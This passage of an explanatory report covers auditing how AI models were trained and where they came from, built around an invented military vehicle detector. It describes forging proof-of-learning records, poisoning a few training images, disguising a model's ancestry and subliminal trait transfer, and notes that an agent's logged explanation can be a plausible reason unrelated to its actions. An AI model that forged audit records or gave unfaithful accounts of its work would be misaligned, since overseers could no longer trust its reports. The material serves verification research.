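An investigator who did obtain the contractor's data and settings might retrain the detector to see whether it still mistakes the bus for an armoured vehicle. The new detector would probably have different weights, because developers usually start from random weights, or add a few random ones to an existing model, and then train it on the images in a random order. They can record the seed, a number a computer uses to generate its random choices, but different types of processor can generate different choices from the same seed.

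Even with the same random choices, the arithmetic can differ. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the result. In the common 64-bit format:

(0.1 − 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.2

(0.1 + 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.20000000000000004

In the second line, the computer rounds the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 slightly upwards, and the excess remains after it subtracts 0.1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) uses the same three numbers to show that order also matters in two of the shorter formats common in machine learning.

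Training involves an enormous number of these sums, most of them done on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware. Software may also test several methods just before a run and pick the fastest, so the order can change between runs on the same machine. Suliman and colleagues found that turning this testing off made repeated runs on one GPU identical, but two different GPU models still gave different results.

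These differences start in the last digits and can grow. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, training on different types of GPU can give two models different weights even with the same seed and data order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that runs that differ only by effects this small produce meaningfully different models, and that a retrained model can get individual examples wrong that it used to get right. The school bus could be one of those examples.

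Different weights would matter less if every version behaved alike. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this by training 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer comparing these scores would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

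The researchers then tested the copies on altered versions of the test photographs, such as ones with simulated snow. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times its value on the usual test. They found no clear correlation between a copy's score on the usual test and its score on the altered photographs. In a separate test on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies typically gave different answers for about half the images.

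D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. A gap in the data is a different cause of failure. If the training set contains no buses, every version of the detector would probably have trouble with them, whereas with underspecification some versions may fail and others may not, depending on choices as arbitrary as a random seed.

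Starting from an existing model, as the contractor did, does not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network from the same pre-trained weights, and the copies' results again varied much more on altered photographs than on the usual test. They also fine-tuned ten copies of a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of these matched the true rate of disease almost equally well for the four camera types in their training data, but differed markedly for a fifth type that was not in that data.

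Suppose all 12 versions of the ministry's detector used the same training data and found 95 per cent of the tanks in the desert test, but only the ninth, the one the contractor delivered, also marked school buses as tanks. Neither the training data nor the test score would explain the difference. To explain it, the ministry would need the ninth version itself and a record of how the contractor chose it.

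Developers can remove the numerical variation if they accept the drawbacks. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism, where a calculation gives the same result each time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different kinds of hardware. They built their training software for reproducibility, the stricter standard. The software adds numbers in a fixed order on every type of processor, calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and feeds in the data in an order that does not depend on the number of machines.

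The team used this software to train a language model of 1.6 billion weights in about a month, on six machines with eight GPUs each. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and get the same result to the last bit. Training ran about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software. Partly for that reason, the team used about a tenth of the text used for a comparable open model, and its model scores lower on standard tests.

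Larger developers have also worked on the problem. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic end to end. *CertiSum* (2026) extends bit-for-bit agreement to training with 4-bit numbers, which save computing power and memory. It finds that how developers divide the work between processors affects 4-bit training more than training in a common 16-bit format.

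If training is exactly reproducible, an auditor with a complete record of the run can confirm that it produces the delivered weights. This check is valuable, but the auditor cannot run the training in reverse from the weights, so reproducibility will not recover a list of training images that the contractor has lost.

### How much a model can hold

The sizes of models and datasets also limit how much of its training data a model can store. A language model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up about 16 gigabytes. Suppose its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly four bytes per token, that text would take up about 60 terabytes, 3,750 times as much space as the model. The weights have room for less than one hundredth of a bit per token on average.

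There are far more possible texts of 60 terabytes than possible files of 16 gigabytes. So even with all the settings fixed, many different texts must produce identical weights, and no program could recover the exact text in every case. Real text is repetitive, so it contains less information than its size suggests, but ordinary compression programs shrink it only severalfold, while the weights are thousands of times smaller than the text.

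This calculation puts an upper limit on how much of the text the weights can preserve in total, but it does not prove that any particular passage is missing. A model may memorise a few documents word for word and keep almost nothing specific from millions of others. A model that is too small to contain its whole training dataset could therefore still contain a classified report that someone accidentally left in it.

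The limit is also much looser for a system like the detector. If the detector has 200 million 16-bit weights, it takes up 400 megabytes. The contractor's 40,000 images, at one megabyte each, take up 40 gigabytes, 100 times as much. The labels are only boxes and categories and might fit into a few megabytes, in which case the weights would have room to encode every label. The ministry still could not count on recovering the labels, because other combinations of images and labels might have produced the same weights.

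### Reasons never enter the calculation

Each training step calculates new weights from the old weights, a batch of examples, the loss function and settings such as the learning rate. A developer's reasons are not among these inputs and can affect the weights only by changing one of them. Different reasons can lead to the same change.

Suppose two contractors start with the same images and delete the same 3,000 night-time ones, one because their labels were unreliable and the other to raise its test score. If both train their detectors with the same code, settings, seed and hardware, and the software is deterministic on that hardware, the detectors will have identical weights. No analysis of those weights could reveal which contractor had which reason.

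Language models are a partial exception. If the training text included the developers' design notes, the model might repeat a reason from them. An investigator would still have to check the answer against the notes, because a language model can also produce a plausible reason that no developer had.

Much of the training procedure is also not visible in the finished model. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and estimates that there were more than 70 automatic restarts. *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes about the run, calculates that training was running for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

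The team also changed the procedure during the run. Sometimes the loss diverged, meaning it rose instead of falling, and the engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy with a lower learning rate. Early on, they reduced the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. They switched to a simpler method of updating the weights, saw progress stall and switched back. They also moved to a newer version of the training software.

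The final weights contain no record of these events. When the engineers abandoned some steps and returned to a saved copy, the later weights depended only on that copy and on what the team did next. Two months of failed attempts could therefore produce the same weights as a run in which the engineers chose the successful settings on the first try. A buyer might well want to know about the failures, because a model that needed dozens of interventions could be hard to retrain safely after an update.

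People can learn about the failures because the team kept a day-to-day log. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full log so that other researchers could build on the work. The log runs to 114 pages, according to *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a forum post that recommends it as an example of how to track experiments.

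Even good documentation can leave out the reason for a decision. Zhang, Roller and colleagues say they dropped parts of a public text collection because those parts had made training unstable in a smaller model, or because the team had "otherwise deemed" them unsuitable. Another developer could test the claim about instability, but outsiders cannot assess the other exclusions from the paper because the team does not explain what made the text unsuitable.

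### What the remaining traces can establish

One reply to all this is that weights still carry statistical traces of their history, and they do. A detector that performs well at night probably had night-time images in its training data. The effect of such evidence can be written as a formula, in which A and B are two possible histories:

odds of A against B after examining the model = odds before × P(finding | A) / P(finding | B)

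Suppose the ministry initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the contractor trained the detector on night-time images. It estimates that 90 per cent of detectors with such training would pass a night test, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. If the delivered detector passes, the odds become 9 to 1 that the contractor used night-time images. This is useful evidence, but it depends on the estimates, and a detector could also have learned to work at night from the original developer's pre-training data.

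Now let A and B be the two reasons for deleting the same 3,000 images. The weights are equally probable under both, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same. More computing power or a better method of analysis would not change that. Only evidence from outside the weights, such as an email or an engineer's testimony, could shift the odds.

Non-uniqueness therefore means that no method can always recover the exact data, steps and reasons behind a model from its final weights alone. Investigators can still use several methods to draw strong conclusions about particular facts that affect the weights. One is extracting memorised text, which Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, accept as a sound way to prove that a model trained on particular data.

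Proving that data was not used to train a model is harder than proving that it was. If an investigator extracts a recognisable document from a language model, the document or a copy of it was very probably in the training data. If the extraction fails, the developers may never have had the document, or they may have used it without leaving a recoverable trace. Thudi and colleagues concluded that an owner who claims to have removed data from a model can support the claim only by letting outsiders audit the process that produced the model.

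## Recording and verifying the development process

An audit of the training process requires records, most of which developers can create only while they work. Several kinds of document cover different parts of the work, and different people fill them in.

### The documents and who writes them

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the name from the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who assembled the data answer a fixed list of questions about why they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. A misleading answer can be hard to spot. For example, "images from varied terrain" is literally true of 39,000 desert scenes and 1,000 from a forest range. A missing answer is easier to notice if the form asks the right question. A blank beside "Did you remove anything?" would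 prompt an inspector to look for the 3,000 night-time images that were removed.

The developers of a model write its model card, which covers intended uses, test results under different conditions, and known limits. The detector's card would mislead if it reported that the detector found 95 per cent of tanks but omitted the false-alarm rate or the fact that every test image showed a desert. Cards also go out of date. If the contractor copied version eight's results onto version nine's card, the card would accurately report how version eight performed but not how version nine did.

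A bill of materials lists a product's components. Software suppliers already produce these lists so that customers can quickly check whether a product contains a library with a newly discovered flaw. Versions for AI also list models and datasets. Build tools can generate much of the list automatically, but a person has to enter anything that arrived some other way, such as images delivered on a hard disk. A false entry might name the official release of the base model when an engineer had downloaded a copy that a stranger had altered. Even a correct list omits the order of the development steps and the reasons for them.

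Experiment logs record much of the procedure. Tracking software saves the settings, random seed, code version and loss of each training run, and engineers add notes on what they changed and why. If run 9 produced the delivered model but the contractor's log covers only runs 1 to 8 and 10 to 12, somebody deleted run 9 or never recorded it. A full log might show that the contractor compared 12 versions on the same test images and chose the one with the fewest false alarms. The lowest of 12 false-alarm counts probably makes the detector look better than it is.

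Cryptographic hashes and signatures make later changes to all these files detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, or fingerprint. With a sound modern function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. The developer signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that the file has not changed since. If the contractor deposits the fingerprint of its training images with the ministry before training starts, it cannot substitute a better set after an accident without the ministry being able to detect it.

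However, a signature does not guarantee quality. The contractor can validly sign mislabelled images, a false datasheet or a sabotaged model. If the contractor signs only the final weights, the ministry can check that it received the right file but learns nothing about how the contractor made the model.

### A sample record for the detector

A short record for the invented detector might contain these entries.

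| Subject | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Open-weight image model, version 2.1, 200 million weights; fingerprint matches the developer's published one; pre-training data unknown | Engineer who downloaded it |
| Images | 43,000 bought from an archive of military exercises; 40,000 used; other vehicles in the pictures not counted | Data manager |
| Deletions | 3,000 night-time images removed on 14 March because two annotators disagreed on 31 per cent of the labels | Data engineer |
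| Labelling rules | Armoured ambulances and tanks with only the turret showing count as armoured vehicles; burnt-out hulls do not | Head of annotation |
| Training run 9 | Seed 4417; batches of 40; 30 passes; crashed at step 18,200 and resumed with a lower learning rate | Tracking software; engineer's note on the crash |
| Choice of version | Ninth of 12, chosen for fewest false alarms in the desert test | Project leader |
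| Tests | Found 95 per cent of tanks in the desert; no suburban or night test | Test engineer |
| Settings in service | Alert threshold lowered from 0.8 to 0.6 on 2 November at the operators' request | Integration engineer |
| Delivery | Fingerprint and signature of the weights, images, code and this record | Release manager |

An investigator could see from this record that the contractor never tested the detector in a suburb, and could check whether the threshold fell before the school-bus alert. The annotators drew boxes only around armoured vehicles, so someone would have to look through the training images to find out whether any contained a bus.

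The investigator can test the reason given in the entry on deletions if the contractor kept both annotators' labels, which should differ on about 31 per cent of the deleted images. Finding that rate would make the reason plausible, though an engineer who mainly wanted a higher test score could have cited the same figure. The entry on the base model is honest but does not cover most of the detector's history.

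### Models with everything published

A few developers release enough to show how their models were engineered. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduces language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in the United States. The institute published what it calls the model flow, which covers every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency. (A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.) The release includes separate programs for training, for removing duplicate documents and for finding test questions that had leaked into the training data. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, the release also includes training logs and a detailed technical report.

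Other developers have published similar packages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a 16-billion-weight model and its checkpoints from six stages of training, from pre-training to reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds the pairs of preferred and rejected answers that its developers used in the later stages of training. In October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training larger models.

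A developer who starts from somebody else's model can easily fail to meet the standard. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) declines to call the research assistant DR Tulu fully open, even though its developers released their own weights, data and code, because they built it on an open-weight model whose pre-training data and methods are not fully available. The ministry's detector would fall short for the same reason, however well the contractor documented its own work.

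Even a full release leaves out reasons the developers never wrote down, and it is far too large for anyone to read in full. Donaghy and colleagues put the training budget of an earlier Olmo model, with only 1 billion weights, at 4 trillion tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 25,000 years to read that many.

Readers also have to trust that the published files are the ones the developers used. Retraining the model would not confirm this, since the same files can produce different weights on different hardware. An outsider needs some way to check the record piece by piece.

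### Checking a record by replaying parts of it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a check. They wanted to help a model's owner prove who had trained it, and to let a company that spreads training across other people's computers catch workers who return false results. The procedure has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps. It also keeps a list of the examples used in each step, fingerprints of those examples and the settings. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and can have it timestamped.
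2. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer claims that they were random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If they came from another model, that model needs a proof of its own.
3. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and, for each pass through the data, selects the largest moves.
4. The verifier loads the checkpoint before each selected move, repeats the k steps with the listed examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

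Write W for the saved weights at the end of a segment, W′ for the verifier's result and d for a measure of distance. The segment passes if:

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ has to be larger than the differences that hardware produces when someone repeats the training honestly, and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for a small network that classifies photographs. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, repeating one step at a time gave errors of about 0.001. Repeating the entire run of 78,000 steps gave an error of about 0.96, so the verifier must check short segments.

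Training the detector for 30 passes of 1,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, would produce 300 files of 400 megabytes each, a modest 120 gigabytes in all. If the ministry repeated one 100-step segment per pass, it would redo a tenth of the training.

It would also see most of the contractor's data. Jia and colleagues let a developer withhold its examples until the verifier asks for them, and they give a formula for the share the verifier can expect to need. With Q segments checked per pass, S steps in a pass and E passes, the share is:

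1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

Here that is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent of the images, so a contractor that agreed to a spot check to keep its images private would hand over nearly all of them.

The requirement in step 2 is even harder to meet. The contractor started from a downloaded model, so a complete proof must include the original developer's proof of how it was pre-trained. Without that, the ministry can verify the fine-tuning but not the pre-training.

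### How the check can fail

Later researchers found ways to defeat the original procedure. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe two kinds of attack. A cheat can choose starting weights that look random but are close to those of the finished model, or can construct or reorder training examples so that the training steps lead to the weights the cheat wants. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that some of the weaknesses may persist until researchers understand the mathematics of training better.

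Choi and colleagues say a sound check must meet two conditions. The record must be faithful, meaning the listed data leads from one checkpoint to the next. It must also be unique, meaning the developer could not have found a second dataset that leads to the same weights. The single-weight model from the previous section fails the second condition because both of its datasets take the weight from 1 to 1.5 and then to 1.75, so a verifier who repeated every step would accept either one.

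To make a second dataset harder to find, Choi and colleagues have the developer commit in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer then cannot later choose starting weights or an order to support a false account of the training. This works poorly for reinforcement learning because the model generates much of its own data during training, and the developer cannot fix the order of examples that do not yet exist.

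For faithfulness they add a cheap test based on memory. A model usually does slightly better on examples it has just seen. For an example x and weights W, the test calculates:

M(x, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on x

Suppose the average held-out loss is 0.60 both before and after a segment, while the loss on one image falls from 0.61 to 0.45. M then rises from −0.01 to 0.15, which suggests the segment included that image. One image is weak evidence, but an average over many can show whether the developer skipped a substantial part of the listed data. In tests on language models, M was highest on average at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the examples, and then declined.

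All the checks together can use as little as 1.3 per cent of the computing used for the original run. But Choi and colleagues expect any efficient check to miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few examples, and they do not claim that their tests can withstand every attack. They also assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data and weights.

Random checks are likely to miss small falsifications. If the contractor falsified 15 of its 300 segments and the ministry replayed 30 at random, the ministry would have about an 80 per cent chance of replaying at least one false segment. If the contractor falsified only one, the chance would be 10 per cent. An attacker who needs only a few poisoned images to plant a fault could accept that risk.

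Two recent systems try to tighten the check. *ReplayAudit* (2026), designed for customers who outsource the fine-tuning of a language model, drops the tolerance and requires the replay to match to the last bit, because a cheating trainer could add up many shifts that are each small enough to pass. It achieved exact matches when the auditor's hardware and software matched the trainer's. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replays with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour, and was tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The method can also be used to check whether particular data was left out of a run, which nobody can establish from the final weights alone.

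### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

Replay requires the contractor to share its data with the verifier. A contractor that refuses could instead train the detector on hardware that provides evidence of what it ran. Such hardware has a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A ministry can check this signed statement, called an attestation, remotely before it trusts the machine. Nvidia's current chips extend the protected area to the GPU and encrypt the links between processors.

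The attestation itself takes only about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026). On older machines, where only the main processor has a sealed area, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) finds that full-scale training inside it is often impractical. Its system instead sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and the sealed area rechecks a random sample of them.

With attestation, the ministry has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the contractor. *OVIG* (2026) calls attestation an important but incomplete safeguard, because attackers have found weaknesses in the isolation it depends on. The ministry would also have to consider whether a foreign government could compel the manufacturer to sign false statements.

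Zero-knowledge proofs let a contractor convince a ministry that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The contractor first publishes a short commitment, which prevents it from later changing the model's weights or training images. The contractor then rewrites the arithmetic of training as equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all. The ministry can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes a great deal of computing.

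*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compiles reported resource requirements and adds new measurements. Several of the systems produce proofs of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. The figures come from different hardware and security levels, so they give only a rough comparison.

| What the proof shows | Size of model | Reported time to produce it |
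|---|---|---|
| One LoRA step followed from the committed data and weights | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre GPU |
| The same, in a newer system | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs |
| A training step added the promised privacy noise | Up to 11 million weights | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core |
| The finished model reaches a stated score on the auditor's data | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations |

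The proof in the first row takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step. At that rate, proving a run of 30,000 steps on one GPU would take between 42 and 86 days. Memory is also a constraint. Xia and colleagues found that a fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights did not fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory but fit on one with 80. This would be practical for a defence contractor's short and important fine-tuning run, but not for pre-training a large model, in which every weight changes over a much longer run.

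The last row comes from *zkLLMPoT* by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), who consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model. They instead prove that the trained model's score on a test falls within an acceptable range. The auditor sets the measure and the range, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test examples, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. This is useful to a tester who is not allowed to see the weights, but it provides no traceability, because a model could reach the required score whatever data it was trained on.

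*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes another design, closer to what the investigator needs. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that the result is correct. The ministry might ask how many of the 40,000 images were darker than a given level, and get a reliable number without seeing any of them.

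None of these methods checks the quality of the data. If an annotator labelled a lorry as a tank, the hardware would still attest to the training and the proof would still be valid.

### When a true record does not predict behaviour

Even a complete and verified record may not let a careful reader predict what the model will do. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they named subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then became more likely to name the teacher's animal as its favourite, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned animals.

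Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models and found the effect fragile. One model, Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions about favourite animals. After LoRA training on 10,000 outputs from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose to up to 50.4 per cent when the researchers used Qwen's default opening instruction in both training and testing, but was only 12.9 per cent when they left that instruction out of the test. With an opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT in both stages, it rose to up to 97.9 per cent. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small added set.

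Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), however, found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect also occurs outside LoRA. In Pythia-160M, a small model, the preference passed to the student even when they trained all its weights. It also passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though usually much more weakly. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97 per cent of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group. When the two differed in both starting weights and data order, 19 per cent did, and the typical increase among those was under one percentage point. The strength of the effect therefore depends heavily on how closely the two models are related.

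To find the signal in the numbers, the same researchers replaced each number with a random one, drawn so that every number still occurred as often as in the teacher's output. These scrambled lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in the Olmo models tested. Part of the preference was therefore encoded in how often each number appeared, and nobody reading the lists would recognise that pattern as a liking for elephants.

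*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that apparently harmless data may cause behaviour that inspecting the data's meaning would not reveal. Most of these experiments passed harmless preferences between language models, so they do not show how often an image detector would pick up a fault this way. But developers do use models to label or generate training data. If the contractor had done so, a datasheet that described only the finished labels would leave out an important fact about which model produced them. Tang and colleagues found that two teacher models with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. A useful record would therefore cover the teacher's training as well as its output.

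### When AI agents do the engineering

AI systems now do part of the work that these records describe. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using software tools, can write the training code, clean the data and start the runs. Its log can include the instructions it received, the files it opened, every command it ran, each change to the code and the test results. Few human engineers leave such a detailed record. If an agent deleted the night-time images, the log could show the command it used and what it had read just before.

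The log might also contain the engineer's goal. An engineer who instructs an agent to "get the desert score above 95 per cent" leaves a written record, which a conversation between colleagues would not have done. An investigator could reasonably suspect that the deletion served that goal.

The agent's own recorded explanation, such as "removing these images because the labels are unreliable", is weaker evidence because it may be a plausible reason that had little to do with the command. The log also does not explain why the human engineer wanted 95 per cent. Rerunning the agent may not help, since it can take different steps on the same task, and its supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model.

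*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (DoW), sets rules for the department's software and has a section on using AI to develop it. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

Under the instruction, developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI system generates or modifies. They must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and review it and test its security much as they would for code written by people. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. The department's units may use only approved AI tools for its proprietary software, and those tools must allow designated authorities to audit and monitor their use.

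The main rule on records requires software projects to list the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" in an evidence package, alongside the software's bill of materials. Other clauses require a machine-readable history of how the developers built the software and a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody. Together, these rules would let an investigator find out which AI tool helped write the detector's code and whether anyone had altered the finished program since.

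The list of datasets may not cover the detector's own training data. It covers datasets used to "generate or test" software, and a contractor could argue that this means the data behind its coding tools and tests, not the 40,000 images used to set the detector's weights. An official could reply that training does generate the detector, and that DoW says the list is meant to support the "traceability of AI-driven components". A contract that names the training images would avoid the dispute.

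The section on AI-assisted development does not explicitly require projects to keep the agent's instructions, its command history or the reviewer's reasons for approving a change. A tool that permits auditing may record much of this, but the records last only as long as somebody stores them. A project that keeps only what the list requires could therefore show which version of which model wrote the script that deleted the night-time images, but not what anyone had asked the model to do.

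The instruction also exempts software that the department funds from its research and prototype budgets, until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Developers often choose their data and base model during research and prototyping. If the contractor built the detector as a prototype and discarded its logs, the duty to document it would begin after the people who made those choices had moved on to other work.

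## Working out a model's ancestry and training data afterwards

Suppose the contractor discarded its prototype logs, and the engineer who downloaded the base model has left the company. If the ministry holds the detector's weights, its engineers can still compare them with those of other models. If the contractor runs the detector on its own computers, the ministry's engineers can only send it inputs and study the outputs.

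In either case, the existing model that the detector came from is easier to identify than the images that trained it. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of the parent model intact, whereas a single training image may have almost no effect on the weights. Researchers have tested most of the methods below only on language models, so the reported accuracy figures may not hold for an image detector.

### Comparing two sets of weights

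A cryptographic fingerprint cannot link a fine-tuned model to its parent, because changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that still work after fine-tuning. They rely on the fact that a network's hidden units, the nodes between its input and output, have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections does not change the network's outputs.

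When developers start from random weights, chance determines which unit ends up in which position. Two models with separate random starts would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by coincidence. Fine-tuning adjusts the parent's weights where they are, so a fine-tuned model should have units similar to its parent's in the same positions.

To test for a link, an investigator measures how similar the two models' weights are, then reorders one model's hidden units at random and measures again, many times. If the models are unrelated, the original order is just one more random order, and its similarity is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled copies. With T shuffled copies and no ties:

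p = (1 + number of shuffled copies more similar than the original) / (T + 1)

If the ministry makes 999 shuffled copies and the original is more similar than all of them, p = 1/1000. Unrelated models would give a result this extreme once in 1,000 tests. The probability that the models are unrelated also depends on how plausible the link was beforehand, so it is not necessarily 1 in 1,000. If the ministry compares its detector with 1,000 unrelated models, it should expect about one match this strong by chance, so a wide search needs a stricter threshold.

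Zhu and colleagues used 99 shuffles, which cannot give a p-value below 0.01. For stronger evidence, they also used a faster method that pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. They compared 21 language models of the same design (210 pairs) and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent, Meta's Llama 2.

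Similar training data does not produce false matches. When the researchers trained two models on the same text from separate random starts, the tests found no link between them. This is useful to a ministry because many contractors may buy images from the same archive.

A supplier can try to hide a model's parent by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The outputs stay the same, but the units are no longer in the parent's positions, so these tests fail. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a test that withstands shuffling, for a type of layer that calculates two values for each hidden unit and multiplies them. The investigator pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other, first using one set of values and then the other. If the models are related, the two pairings agree even after shuffling, because shuffling moves both values together.

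The more robust test gave values near zero for every pair of related models the researchers tried, even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. Across 141 unrelated pairs, the values were distributed much as true p-values would be. But the researchers have not proved that the test's false alarms stay at the stated rate, and nobody can list every way to disguise a model's ancestry.

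Even a clear match does not show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. The tests also do not detect distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. A distilled model can have its own random starting weights, and Zhu and colleagues count it as independent.

The hidden units in image networks also have no natural order, so the shuffle test should in principle work for the ministry's detector. If the contractor's record names version 2.1 of an open-weight model as the base, an engineer could check that entry by downloading version 2.1 and comparing it with the detector.

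### Testing ancestry from outputs alone

If the contractor keeps the weights, the ministry can compare the models' behaviour instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same short random prompts to a suspected parent and a suspected child, and counts how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often the child agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. It reports a link only if the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than every control does.

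Suppose the child agrees with the suspected parent on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts, or 40 per cent, and with the closest control on 1,050, or 35 per cent. Write m for the average of the two rates, here 0.375. The standard test for comparing two proportions gives:

z = (0.40 − 0.35) / √(2 × m × (1 − m) / 3,000) = 0.05 / 0.0125 = 4

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in the parent's favour only about three times in 100,000. The researchers then use a stricter threshold to account for the number of controls.

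They tried the method on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the links it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links. They got similar accuracy with only 500 prompts per model by choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree.

Using more prompts increased the number of both real and false links reported. With a large enough sample, even a small similarity becomes statistically significant, and that similarity may come from shared training data instead of shared ancestry. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, 55 per cent of the reported links were real in a collection of general-purpose models, but fewer than 10 per cent were real in a more varied collection. To test a detector of armoured vehicles, the ministry would need several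 unrelated ones as controls, and these may be hard to obtain.

Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. A supplier could add noise to the outputs or fine-tune the model until little of the parent's behaviour remained. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that may have several relatives. It returns a list of candidates that has at least a chosen probability of including all the true relatives.

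Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, doubt that similar outputs are reliable evidence of ancestry. They found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and one derived from it. Their own test uses the order of the parent's training data and, like the memory test for training records, relies on models doing better on recent examples. Because developers usually shuffle their data before training, a model with no connection to that training run should not tend to assign higher probability to the later examples than to the earlier ones.

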